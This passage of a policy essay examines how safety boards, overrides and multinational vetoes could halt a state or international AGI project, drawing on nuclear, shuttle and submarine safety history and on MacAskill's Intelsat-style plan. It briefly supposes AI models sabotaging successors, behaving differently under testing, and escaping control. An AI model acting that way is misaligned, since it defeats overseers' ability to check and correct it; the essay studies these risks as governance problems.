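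Even under the strong charter, 5,000 copies working for 30 days could do 150,000 copy-days of work, which would take a single copy about 411 years. If the model tried to plant a flaw in its successor, a month would probably be enough. The charter should therefore cap the number of copies as well as the number of days. A limit of 100 copies would reduce the total to about eight years' work, which people would have a better chance of checking.

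The president could order the custodians to start the model without a valid override, or replace them with people who would obey. But at least two people would have to knowingly break the law, and the president could no longer describe the decision as the board's.

### Should elected leaders have the last word?

Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that presidential control is democratic because officials answer to the president, who answers to the voters. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If five experts stopped a project and a hostile state then built AGI first, voters would have no way to remove the experts.

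Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) made a similar argument about the Anthropic dispute. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he agreed with Lin that the phrase "national security" should not end judicial review, but objected to a company holding a private veto over lawful military operations. A president would also know things the board did not, because Hastings-Woodhouse's plan keeps strategy outside the board's authority. For example, a model with a small risk of sabotage might be the best available defence against a cyberattack already under way.

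Part of the reply is that Congress is elected too. A safety board would enforce conditions that Congress had passed and a president had normally signed, so its veto would be very different from a private company's. In her *Slaughter* dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of replacing a democratic system with total executive control, according to FEDmanager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*. Slaughter herself said that presidents could now replace watchdogs with "lapdogs".

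Elections are also a poor check on overrides, because voters cannot punish a president for a secret override or vote to undo a loss of control. A signed order with the board's objection attached would meet Hamilton's concern better than an informal instruction, since it would show who was responsible.

These safeguards depend on a legislature and courts that the executive does not control. China's constitution makes the Communist Party's leadership the defining feature of the political system, and the country's highest court answers to the legislature, which the party also leads. Even with excellent experts and strict rules, a safety board in a Chinese state project would have nobody independent to turn to if the leadership overruled it.

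The board's error rate is a reason to allow some kind of override. In the earlier illustration, a 4-of-5 rule blocked 26.3 percent of safe models and, when members made independent mistakes, 96.9 percent of unsafe ones. If one model in five is unsafe, the board would refuse about 21 safe models and 19 unsafe ones out of every 100 it reviewed, so slightly more than half of its refusals would be mistakes. But if a president overrode every refusal, almost half of the models released this way would be unsafe. The president should have to explain what the board got wrong or did not know before overriding it.

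## What happened when safety officials in other state programmes tried to stop work?

No AGI safety board exists, so there is no record of one opposing a president or a programme director. But the US government has given safety officials a formal role in its work on reactors, spacecraft, submarines and nuclear weapons, and some have objected when a programme faced a deadline. In two well-documented disputes, over a nuclear reactor and a space shuttle flight, the work went ahead anyway. Safety rules withstood pressure better in the Navy's submarine fleet, at a plutonium laboratory and in launches of nuclear-powered spacecraft.

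### The Fermi reactor

In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, advised it on the dangers. The committee reviewed applications to build power reactors but could not refuse a permit, and the AEC kept the committee's reports private.

In January 1956 a group of companies under Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, applied to build a 100-megawatt fast breeder reactor, which they planned to name after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The site on Lake Erie was seven miles from a city of 20,000 people and about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. A fast breeder produces at least as much nuclear fuel as it consumes. This one would be cooled by liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The Atomic Energy Commission's experimental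 breeder in Idaho was far smaller, and part of its core had melted during a test two months earlier.

On 6 June the committee told the AEC that it did not have enough information to be sure the company could run the reactor at that site "without public hazard". Members agreed on the letter but disagreed about how likely further experiments were to settle their doubts. According to the NRC's official history, Harvey Brooks, who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, was about 95 percent confident that they would, while some colleagues were only 50 percent confident. Some members wanted the company to build a prototype at a remote site first. Brooks explained that new technologies always bring surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail", which a list of planned experiments would miss.

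The AEC was in a hurry to show that private companies could develop nuclear power, while Democrats in Congress were pushing a bill for the government to build the reactors itself. On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that Cisler's company would break ground on 8 August and that he intended to be there, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee. The AEC then offered the full letter to its oversight committee in Congress, but only if it was kept confidential. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the oversight committee, refused that condition. The AEC would not give the letter to the governor of Michigan.

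On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one, with Murray against, to let the company build the reactor but not operate it until the safety problems were resolved. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit with so much unsettled, but argued that waiting might delay a very important programme. Murray asked his colleagues to include the split vote in the press release, and they refused.

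The AEC took some account of its experts' advice. It promised more research on fast reactors, and the committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told members that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice. Brooks thought the committee should describe the risk cautiously and leave the commissioners to decide how much to accept. The committee did that job well, but it had no power to stop the project if the commissioners accepted more risk than its members would have.

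The condition on the permit was also weaker than it sounded, because after several years of construction, refusing an operating licence would cost far more than refusing the permit would have in 1956. Three unions challenged the permit, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1961, reasoning that the AEC needed a definitive finding of safety only before the reactor operated. Justice William O. Douglas warned in dissent that by then the momentum would be on the company's side.

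The committee got further chances to review the reactor. In the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1962), it considered a request to start at no more than one megawatt of heat, a small fraction of full power. On 5 October 1966, after the reactor had moved to higher power, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. Brooks had worried about just this sort of trivial detail. Nobody was hurt. The AEC's staff had predicted that the building could contain a serious meltdown, but this accident was too small to test the prediction. More than three years later, according to the committee's *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969), the company was still preparing to restart.

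Congress responded to the dispute in 1957. Anderson attached three reforms to a bill on accident insurance that the AEC and the nuclear industry badly wanted. The reforms gave the committee a basis in statute, made its reports public and required a public hearing on each reactor. The AEC disliked them but accepted them to get the insurance. Supporters of an AGI safety board could likewise attach the board to the first law that funds the project.

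Even after this dispute, Congress would not give the committee a veto. Representative Chet Holifield proposed that an unfavourable report should bar the AEC from issuing a licence, but the House overwhelmingly rejected the idea. The law Congress passed also let the AEC keep choosing the committee's members. The AEC could still overrule its experts, though publicity made it harder to do so quietly.

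### Shuttle flight STS-121

NASA's dispute in 2006 was public from the start. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia had broken up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from its external fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Investigators wanted NASA to have a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme. By 2006 its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, could each vote "no-go" at the review before each flight, but NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, made the final decision.

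The disagreement was about 37 small foam ramps that kept ice from forming on brackets along the tank. Engineers believed that no piece heavier than 0.2 pounds would come off a ramp, but they could not prove it. Spaceflight Now reported that a large chunk of a new design blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old design lost only a little foam. NASA could either fly with ramps it knew were flawed or wait for engineers to invent better ones. The engineers were divided, and in April Griffin decided to fly with the old ramps, according to SpaceNews.

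At the June review, O'Connor and Scolese both voted no-go. A NASA briefing transcript published by SpaceRef indicates that they were essentially alone in the final poll. But other engineers shared their view. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reports that propulsion specialists from three NASA centres had called the risk "unacceptable" and warned that a catastrophe could easily happen during the life of the programme. Spaceflight Now reported that the flight would be the first in the shuttle's history with a system that NASA formally classed as an unacceptable risk.

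O'Connor and Scolese nevertheless accepted Griffin's decision, because they thought the foam endangered the shuttle more than its crew. They wrote in *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (O'Connor and Scolese, 2006) that they wanted to redesign the ramps before the flight but believed the astronauts could return safely. If foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle could collect them. In the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, O'Connor said that everyone at the review considered the risk to the crew acceptable.

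Griffin's explanation, in *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*, relied on the same refuge, but he also considered the schedule. NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010, and a long delay would have left less time for the remaining flights. Griffin preferred to risk a shuttle in 2006 rather than add to the pressure to hurry later. This was a serious argument, since rushed work is also dangerous, but he could have reduced the pressure by cancelling some flights or moving the retirement date.

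The shuttle Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely, but one safe flight does not show that Griffin was right. If the ramps had a 1 percent chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, STS-121 would almost certainly have survived, but the chance of at least one loss over the programme's last 21 flights would have been about 19 percent with the same ramps. NASA later redesigned them.

NASA handled the disagreement much better than it had in 1986, when the most senior managers approved the launch of Challenger without hearing that engineers had objected to launching in cold weather. In 2006 the administrator and the public knew who disagreed and why. An AGI project could be as open, at least with Congress, but it could not easily provide a fallback like the space station, where the shuttle crew could have taken refuge. A director who wanted to run a suspect model might argue that staff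 could always switch it off, but that would hold only if the model could not do lasting harm before they did.

### Submarines after the Thresher

The American submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, about 200 miles off Massachusetts, killing all 129 people aboard. The U.S. Navy immediately limited how deep its other submarines could go. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let seawater into the engine room.

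The Navy had evidence of weak joints before the submarine Thresher sailed. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the checks would not delay the ship. About 14 percent were below standard. If the rest were similar, the submarine had more than 400 poor joints. No rule required the Navy to deal with the problem before the ship sailed.

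The Navy responded by setting up the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE) that December. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, who was in charge of the programme's technical requirements, described it to Congress a few months after the Columbia accident, when NASA was looking for a model to follow (Sullivan, 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*).

SUBSAFE divides authority among three offices. A programme manager controls the money and the schedule. A separate technical authority sets the engineering requirements and decides whether a proposed solution meets them. A safety and quality office checks that the shipyard has done the work correctly. A manager who is running late can choose the quickest solution that the technical authority accepts, but cannot relax a requirement alone.

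The programme also has a narrow purpose, which is to keep the sea out and make sure that a submarine can surface if water gets in. For each part it covers, the shipyard needs records of tests, measurements or inspections that somebody else can verify. An experienced engineer's assurance that a joint is sound does not count. This makes disputes easier to settle, because whether a test result exists does not depend on the programme manager's view of the risk.

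Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. It has lost one since then, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and did not have SUBSAFE certification. No certified submarine has ever sunk, according to the Naval Sea Systems Command. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 21 submarines since 1963. Some of the difference has other causes, since many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats and the Navy has also improved its designs and training in other ways. But going more than 60 years without losing a certified submarine would be very unlikely if the programme had done nothing.

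The Navy kept these rules throughout the Cold War, while it was competing with the Soviet fleet, but it made exceptions. It put off Scorpion's full safety work, partly to get the submarine back to sea sooner, and let it operate under a depth limit. The cause of Scorpion's sinking is still disputed, and the Navy believes that certification would not have prevented it. Even so, a programme can keep a perfect record for certified vessels while its leaders send others to sea uncertified. An AGI project could do the same by calling a model a prototype and exempting it from the gates.

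### Plutonium work at Los Alamos

The work that stopped at Los Alamos in 2013 was part of the nuclear weapons programme itself. Technicians at the laboratory's plutonium facility, PF-4, have to keep pieces of plutonium far enough apart to avoid a criticality accident, a sudden chain reaction that can give anyone nearby a fatal dose of radiation. In August 2011 some of them put eight plutonium rods side by side to take a photograph. Nobody was hurt, but the laboratory had come close to an accident.

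Staff from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the advisory body that oversees such sites, reviewed the laboratory's precautions in May 2013. They found "significant non-compliances" with official requirements, the board told the energy secretary (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2013). The laboratory had recorded 15 breaches of its criticality rules in the first half of that year, as many as in all of 2012, according to a trade report reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a local watchdog.

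The board could not order a halt, but Neile Miller could apply more pressure as acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which pays for the laboratory's weapons work. She telephoned the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, and recommended that he shut the plutonium operations immediately, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing*. McMillan paused PF-4's programme work on 27 June, as NNSA (2013) confirmed. The board sent its formal letter to the energy secretary 18 days later.

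The halt lasted more than a year for some of the work. NNSA told the board that workers could resume each procedure only after managers had reviewed it, documented the review and approved a restart. After a year, they had resumed about two-thirds of the work. In November 2015, the Department of Energy was still checking whether other plutonium operations were ready (Department of Energy, 2016), and the most hazardous work did not restart until 2016.

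The laboratory faced plenty of pressure to move faster. The halt delayed warhead testing and production, and the laboratory estimated in 2013 that it was losing more than $1 million of productivity a day, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which drew on the Center for Public Integrity's reporting. The total cost is unknown because operations resumed at different times. Workers could also earn bonuses for meeting deadlines.

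Restarting one procedure at a time probably helped keep the halt in place, because the laboratory could show progress by resuming simpler tasks while the most dangerous ones stayed paused. If McMillan had had to either open the whole building or keep it all shut, waiting would have become harder to justify every month until he opened it. This is a practical reason to let an AGI board grant partial approval.

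The halt came late, however. Reviewers had identified many of the problems since 2006, according to a later trade report on the Los Alamos Study Group's website, so the laboratory had operated with those problems for about seven years. The board's warnings led to a halt only when a senior official and the laboratory's own director agreed with them. The halt also did not solve every problem. After hazardous work resumed, technicians cleaned up a plutonium spill with a material that could have started a fire, and a later report found that the laboratory had only 10 of the 27 criticality safety engineers it needed.

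### Nuclear-powered spacecraft

The US government also applies a safety gate to its own missions before anything has gone wrong. Some spacecraft carry plutonium because its heat can produce electricity where sunlight is weak. In 1964 an American satellite failed to reach orbit, and its generator burned up and scattered about a kilogram of plutonium through the atmosphere.

President Jimmy Carter set up the approval process in a 1977 directive. An agency that wanted to launch a substantial amount of nuclear material had to analyse what could go wrong. An interagency panel then reviewed the analysis independently. The launch could not go ahead without approval from the president, who could leave the decision to the White House science office.

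In August 2019, Trump replaced the directive with a memorandum that restructured a process dating from the 1970s, as CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New Memorandum Mean for Nuclear-Powered Space Missions?* explains. The White House's *Presidential memorandum launch spacecraft containing space nuclear systems* sets three tiers based on the type of system, the potential hazard and national security. A government mission is in the highest tier if, for example, there is at least a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that would give any member of the public more than 25 rem of radiation, about 40 times what an average American receives in a year. The president or the science office must approve those launches. In the two lower tiers, the head of the sponsoring agency can approve the launch.

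Numerical thresholds make it harder for an agency to avoid White House approval by describing a dangerous mission as routine. But the agency's own safety analysis helps determine the tier, so an optimistic estimate could keep the decision inside the agency. An independent board reviews the analysis for the upper two tiers, but a mission wrongly placed in the lowest tier might never reach the board. An AGI project with similar tiers would need someone independent to assign each model to a tier.

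There is no well-known case in which the White House refused a launch, perhaps because the reviews encouraged engineers to build safer generators, or because missions applied so late that refusal was almost unthinkable. The Cassini probe to Saturn carried about 33 kilograms of plutonium fuel and cost around $3 billion. The White House approved it on 3 October 1997, 12 days before launch. A refusal then would have left a finished spacecraft on the launch pad. The process can make a mission wait for independent review, but nobody knows whether it could stop one that the president wanted.

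### The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum

Pentagon leaders now want fewer obstacles to military AI. On 9 January 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises them. In the memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

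Hegseth's sentence is weak evidence of the Pentagon's attitude to misaligned AI, because he did not define "alignment". He may have meant that the Pentagon should use models even if they might pursue the wrong goals, which is how an AI safety researcher would read it. But he could also have meant that officials should not wait until every office agrees. The surrounding sentences are about how quickly the department learns and adopts new technology, and elsewhere in the memorandum he used "aligned" and "aligns" in the ordinary sense of agreeing with a policy.

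Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers", and told them to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Officials must rank AI projects by speed and impact. Each of the main projects has a single accountable leader. SUBSAFE deliberately denies its programme managers that kind of control over technical requirements.

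The memorandum covers using AI throughout the department, not building AGI, but an AGI project under the Pentagon would inherit these priorities unless its founding law set others. The Barrier Removal Board could waive a capability gate set only by department policy, but not one set by statute.

Trump added safety requirements in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI but also requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape internal behaviour so that the system pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Agencies must test their systems and prioritise research on controlling them.

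Commentators disagreed about whether Trump's memorandum made AI governance more or less cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption, partly because Trump had rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compared the new memorandum with Trump's own earlier policies and saw more caution. Both comparisons are reasonable, but it matters more to a safety board that the memorandum requires tests without naming an independent official who can stop a system that fails them. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractor on a state AGI project might therefore have to give up its own emergency stop, which would make one inside the government more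 important.

### What separates the cases

The table compares the five programmes on the conditions that might explain their results. "Separate careers" means the safety officials did not depend on the programme's manager for their jobs.

| Case | What could safety officials do? | Recent disaster? | Measurable criteria? | Separate careers? | Public reporting? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
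| Fermi reactor | Advise | A partial meltdown in a test | Few | Yes | Only after Murray's disclosure | The AEC issued a conditional permit |
| STS-121 | Vote no-go, subject to the administrator's decision | Columbia, three years earlier | Some, but no proven limit on foam size | Yes | Yes | The flight went ahead |
| SUBSAFE | Withhold certification | Thresher | Yes | Yes | Limited | No certified submarine has sunk |
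| Los Alamos | Advise; the laboratory's director could halt work | A near miss, two years earlier | Yes | Yes, for the board's staff | Yes | Some work stopped for about three years |
| Nuclear launches | Review the safety analysis before a senior official decides | A failed satellite launch, 13 years before the directive | Yes | Mostly | Partial | No launch without approval, but no well-known refusal |

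Safety officials can still be overruled soon after a disaster. In 2006, three years after the loss of Columbia, Griffin overruled two senior officials about foam from the same type of tank. After a disaster, governments seem more likely to create a safety programme, as they did after the loss of Thresher, or to halt work for a time, as NASA did after the Apollo fire of 1967, than to defer to safety officials in later disputes. An AGI project should not plan to learn from disasters, because its first one might be a permanent loss of control.

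The members of the Fermi committee had other jobs, and O'Connor and Scolese worked outside the shuttle programme, so they could speak frankly without losing their positions. But this independence did not make anyone follow their advice, and both the Fermi permit and the shuttle flight went ahead. Publicity led to the reforms of 1957, but it did not stop the permit or the flight either. SUBSAFE has worked with much less public scrutiny, which is mildly encouraging for a classified AGI project. However, the Navy cannot easily hide a missing submarine from its sailors or their families, whereas a secret project might hide a model's sabotage for months.

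Measurable criteria better distinguish the stronger cases from the weaker ones. In the Fermi and shuttle disputes, the experts could not say how much evidence would be enough, so their judgement was set against a more senior official's. A SUBSAFE inspector can point to a missing record, and a Los Alamos reviewer can point to a broken spacing rule. The stronger cases also required approval before work could start or resume. An AGI board could have that second advantage from its first day if its charter required a vote at each gate. Clear criteria would be much harder to write, because researchers cannot yet measure whether a model is aligned as reliably as an inspector can measure a pipe joint.

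Both overrides also depended on a claim that the danger could be dealt with later. The AEC said the company could solve the Fermi reactor's problems before operating it. Griffin said the shuttle's crew would reach orbit safely and could decide there what to do about any damage. Neither claim was foolish, and neither required denying the experts' concerns. An AGI project's director could easily make a similar case for training a larger model now and solving alignment before anyone used it. But unlike a half-built reactor, which has no chain reaction, an unfinished model may already be able to act, as OpenAI's escapes showed.

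Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and they are unusual in being well documented. Some safety officials have probably stopped dangerous work through private conversations, and others may have lost arguments that are still secret, so the rate of overrides could be higher or lower than these cases suggest. The hazards in these cases were also better understood than those of AGI. Engineers knew what seawater does to a weak joint and how much plutonium was dangerous, and nothing they inspected could recognise a test and behave differently during it.

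## Would giving other governments a veto make a stop harder to reverse?

If other governments held part of the authority to stop a project, a halt could last even if the US government changed its mind. A president may be able to dismiss every member of an American safety board, but not the government of Canada or Japan. Other governments might hold this authority through votes in a treaty organisation, switches that shut down a data centre, or pieces of a key needed to run the model.

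The philosopher William MacAskill combines all of these in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. His main aim is to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence, but the same safeguards could help keep a halted project from restarting.

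### Intelsat for AGI

The project would have nine founding members. Five (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with each other. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to develop AGI.

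MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because he thinks a project far ahead of its rivals would have enough of a lead to stop and start. This is risky because the larger models would arrive before any stop, and the members might still refuse to stop.

The United States would get 52 percent of the equity, and votes would be allocated in proportion to equity. The eight other founders would share 15 percent. Countries that had agreed not to train frontier models themselves would get 10 percent, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

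Half the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights so nobody could read them unless six founders agreed.

### Who could block a decision?

MacAskill also drafted a treaty in plain English, but it requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions and omits the count of founders. The table shows how much that changes, assuming that the eight allies split their 15 percent equally and that other governments hold the remaining 33 percent and can vote all of it.

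| Who votes yes? | Share of votes | Founders in favour | Enough for an ordinary decision? | Enough for a major decision under the plan? | Enough for a major decision under the draft treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | No | No | No |
| All nine founders, nobody else | 67% | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except four allied founders | 92.5% | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
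| Everyone except all eight allied founders | 85% | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |

The United States can block any decision. Under the plan, four allied founders with only 7.5 percent of the votes can also block a major decision. Under the draft treaty, all eight allies together would need help from other countries to do so.

The American share of the votes could also rise above 52 percent, because companies may buy equity but get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, enough to pass major decisions alone under the draft treaty. The allies' veto therefore depends on the count of founders, which they would need to insist on putting back into the text.

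### Is a larger training run a major decision?

The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes choosing the company that develops AGI, constraining the goals a model may have, deploying a model and releasing its weights, but not starting a larger training run. The list may not be exhaustive, since MacAskill introduces it with "include". On a strict reading, though, a new run would need only a simple majority, which the United States controls.

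The allies would have some indirect influence. The project would have to follow a "responsible scaling policy", which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. Adopting this policy would take two-thirds of the votes, so allies could insist that it contain capability gates. But the draft does not specify who decides whether a particular run has met the conditions. If this is an ordinary decision, the United States could declare them met. "Enforcement" of the project's agreements is on the list of major decisions, but that might make matters worse, because finding that a run had broken the policy would then take two-thirds of the votes, and the United States could block it.

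Hastings-Woodhouse's board avoids this problem because it needs a supermajority to proceed, not to stop. To make a halt equally hard to reverse, the treaty would have to count every restart, every training run above a set size and every new internal use of a model as a major decision. The phrase "when to deploy a model" might already cover internal use, but MacAskill does not define deployment.

The ban on outside training has a similar gap. A member could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations if the project approved and inspectors could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. Approving such a run is not on the list either, so the United States could apparently use its majority to approve its own runs.

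### How six of nine can hold a key

A majority would find it harder to override the lock on the weights. The project could encrypt them with a key (a very large random number) and divide the key among the founders. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter edition of the plan, suggests dividing it with Shamir's Secret Sharing.

The simplest version needs two holders to recover the secret number. Suppose the number is 7. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 7 and rises by 3 with every step to the right. The first holder learns that the line is at 10 after one step, the second that it is at 13 after two steps, and the third that it is at 16 after three. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One holder alone can't find the number, because a line through a single point can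 cross the axis anywhere.

To require six holders, the project would replace the straight line with a curve that takes six points to determine, and give each founder one point. Any six founders could reconstruct the curve and read off the key. If only five pooled their points, there would still be a curve through those points for every possible key. Real systems use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock, which makes all those keys equally likely, so the five founders would learn nothing about the key.

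Nine founders can form 84 different groups of six, and 28 of those groups exclude the United States. Any of those 28 groups could unlock the model without American consent, but the United States would need five allies to unlock it. Washington might find this harder to accept than the voting rules, which guarantee it a veto. Any four founders could keep the model locked by withholding their points. If those four destroyed their points, nobody could recover the model from the encrypted copy. That stop would be very hard to reverse, but it would apply to only one model.

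### What the lock cannot do

Chips need to read the weights to run a model, and training changes the weights constantly. A complete, readable copy would therefore sit in a data centre for weeks or months. Whoever controlled the building could try to copy it, and if they succeeded, the founders' points would no longer matter. Some chips have protected areas that are harder to steal from, but the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage explained in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that a neural network of "production size" did not fit into them.

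Splitting the key would be most useful after a halt. The project could save an encrypted copy of the model and erase every readable one, and would then need six founders to resume work on it. Observers from the other founding countries could watch the erasure but could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy elsewhere. The engineers would also remember how they built the model, and the United States could train a similar one on its half of the computers.

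Brundage's more modest goal for the international project he proposes is security good enough that nobody could remove the weights without "a highly visible series of decisions with many people involved". This would make it hard to move a halted model to another site in secret, though it would not give any government a veto.

### MAGIC and a "CERN for AI"

Other international designs differ over who would have to justify continuing. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Members would ban other training runs above about 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's threshold. MAGIC would abort training if a model showed signs of dangerous capabilities. It would first try to build provably safe models that matched existing ones. If that failed, it would stop building and wait for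 a breakthrough.

This default is much stricter than MacAskill's, because nobody would have to win a vote to keep the project stopped. But Hausenloy and colleagues don't give a voting rule or name an official who could order a halt. In *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, work would go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had determined that it was safe and beneficial. Those two groups could easily disagree, and the leaders would presumably control the money.

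CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint for a European-led institution, is clearer about votes. Each member country would send a political representative to a board, which would have to approve any significant increase in scale. Countries that invested more could have more votes, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Independent experts on a separate Scaling and Deployment Board would advise the governments and audit the safety rules, but they could not stop a run. The governments could overrule them, as the Atomic Energy Commission overruled the reactor committee in 1956, but several governments would have to agree to do so.

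CFG would also let members suspend or expel a country for deliberately obstructing the institution's mission. This sensibly protects against a government that joins to cause trouble, but a country that repeatedly voted against larger models might face the same accusation. The founding treaty should therefore state that a vote against scaling is never grounds for expulsion.

### Sabotage and false alarms

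Giving nine governments a kill switch would give spies and hackers nine places to attack. A government might also threaten to use its switch to win a trade concession. Suppose each government had a 5 percent chance of wrongly halting the project in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wrongful halt that year would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 percent. If a halt required two governments to act together, the chance would be at most 7 percent, but a government that had spotted a real danger would first have to persuade another.

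A better rule would let one government stop the project for a day but require several to agree to extend the halt. Hastings-Woodhouse uses the same approach to limit sabotage by staff. This rule would work only with a switch that turned the computers off without damaging them.

MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept shared kill switches. He mentions Lukas Finnveden's alternative, in which each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its share if it thought others were breaking the agreement. The expense would discourage frivolous halts but might also discourage necessary ones. A reader commenting on *A Narrow Path*, a plan for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, raised the same concern about companies that would lose money by using a kill switch, and suggested giving the switch to a regulator instead.

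### If the host takes over

The United States could also seize the data centres on its own soil. MacAskill included the kill switches and encrypted weights partly to guard against this. But a switch protects the allies only if US engineers cannot disconnect it, and after a seizure nobody else would be in the building to stop them from trying.

Even if the allies shut down every computer on their territory, the United States would keep half of the total. If effective compute was growing tenfold a year, as in the earlier example, losing half would set the project back by less than four months. The allies' control over chip production might matter more. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that the American industry depends on companies such as ASML in the Netherlands, whose machines nobody can currently replace. Refusing to supply these machines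 would hold back future growth, but the United States could still use the chips it already had. The same report leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

### Would shared control be too slow?

MacAskill concedes that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one, and that it could fall behind competitors or even lose control of its AI through incompetence. The original Intelsat shows that governments can at least set up an international body quickly. Its members signed their first agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the law behind it, and the network reached every continent in 1969.

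The United States began with 60.1 percent of Intelsat's votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed support from other members holding 12.5 percent of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so with their support the United States could eventually pass such a decision even if the Europeans opposed it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

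The 60-day rule suited a satellite network, but it would be a poor template for a safety veto because a government that wanted to proceed could just wait. If one government can halt the project but six must agree to resume it, slow negotiations keep the model off. That helps if the danger is real, but it is harmful if the members need the model to defend themselves against an attack.

Intelsat's first agreements were temporary, and the permanent ones, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent. MacAskill also proposes a temporary treaty, to be replaced within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. But everyone in the 1960s expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. An American lead in AGI might grow, and Forethought acknowledges that if it did, the United States would have less reason to give up influence later. Allies that want a veto over restarts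 would therefore do better to get it in the first treaty.

### Countries left outside

China would not be a founder of MacAskill's project, because he assumes the United States would refuse to include it. He admits his plan might lead to a race or conflict that a global project could avoid. To reduce that risk, he would invite China to join as an ordinary member and leave Taiwan out of the founding group. Countries that stayed outside but stopped training frontier models would get a share of the profits, limited access to the project's AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that refused this offer.

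The money and trade might persuade many smaller states. A nuclear-armed rival would care more about the promise, and would have to trust a project in which the United States had most of the votes. Hausenloy and colleagues instead suggest that the United States and China champion MAGIC together, with a neutral host such as Singapore. This would reassure China more, but both powers would first have to give up their own projects.

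### How likely are governments to agree?

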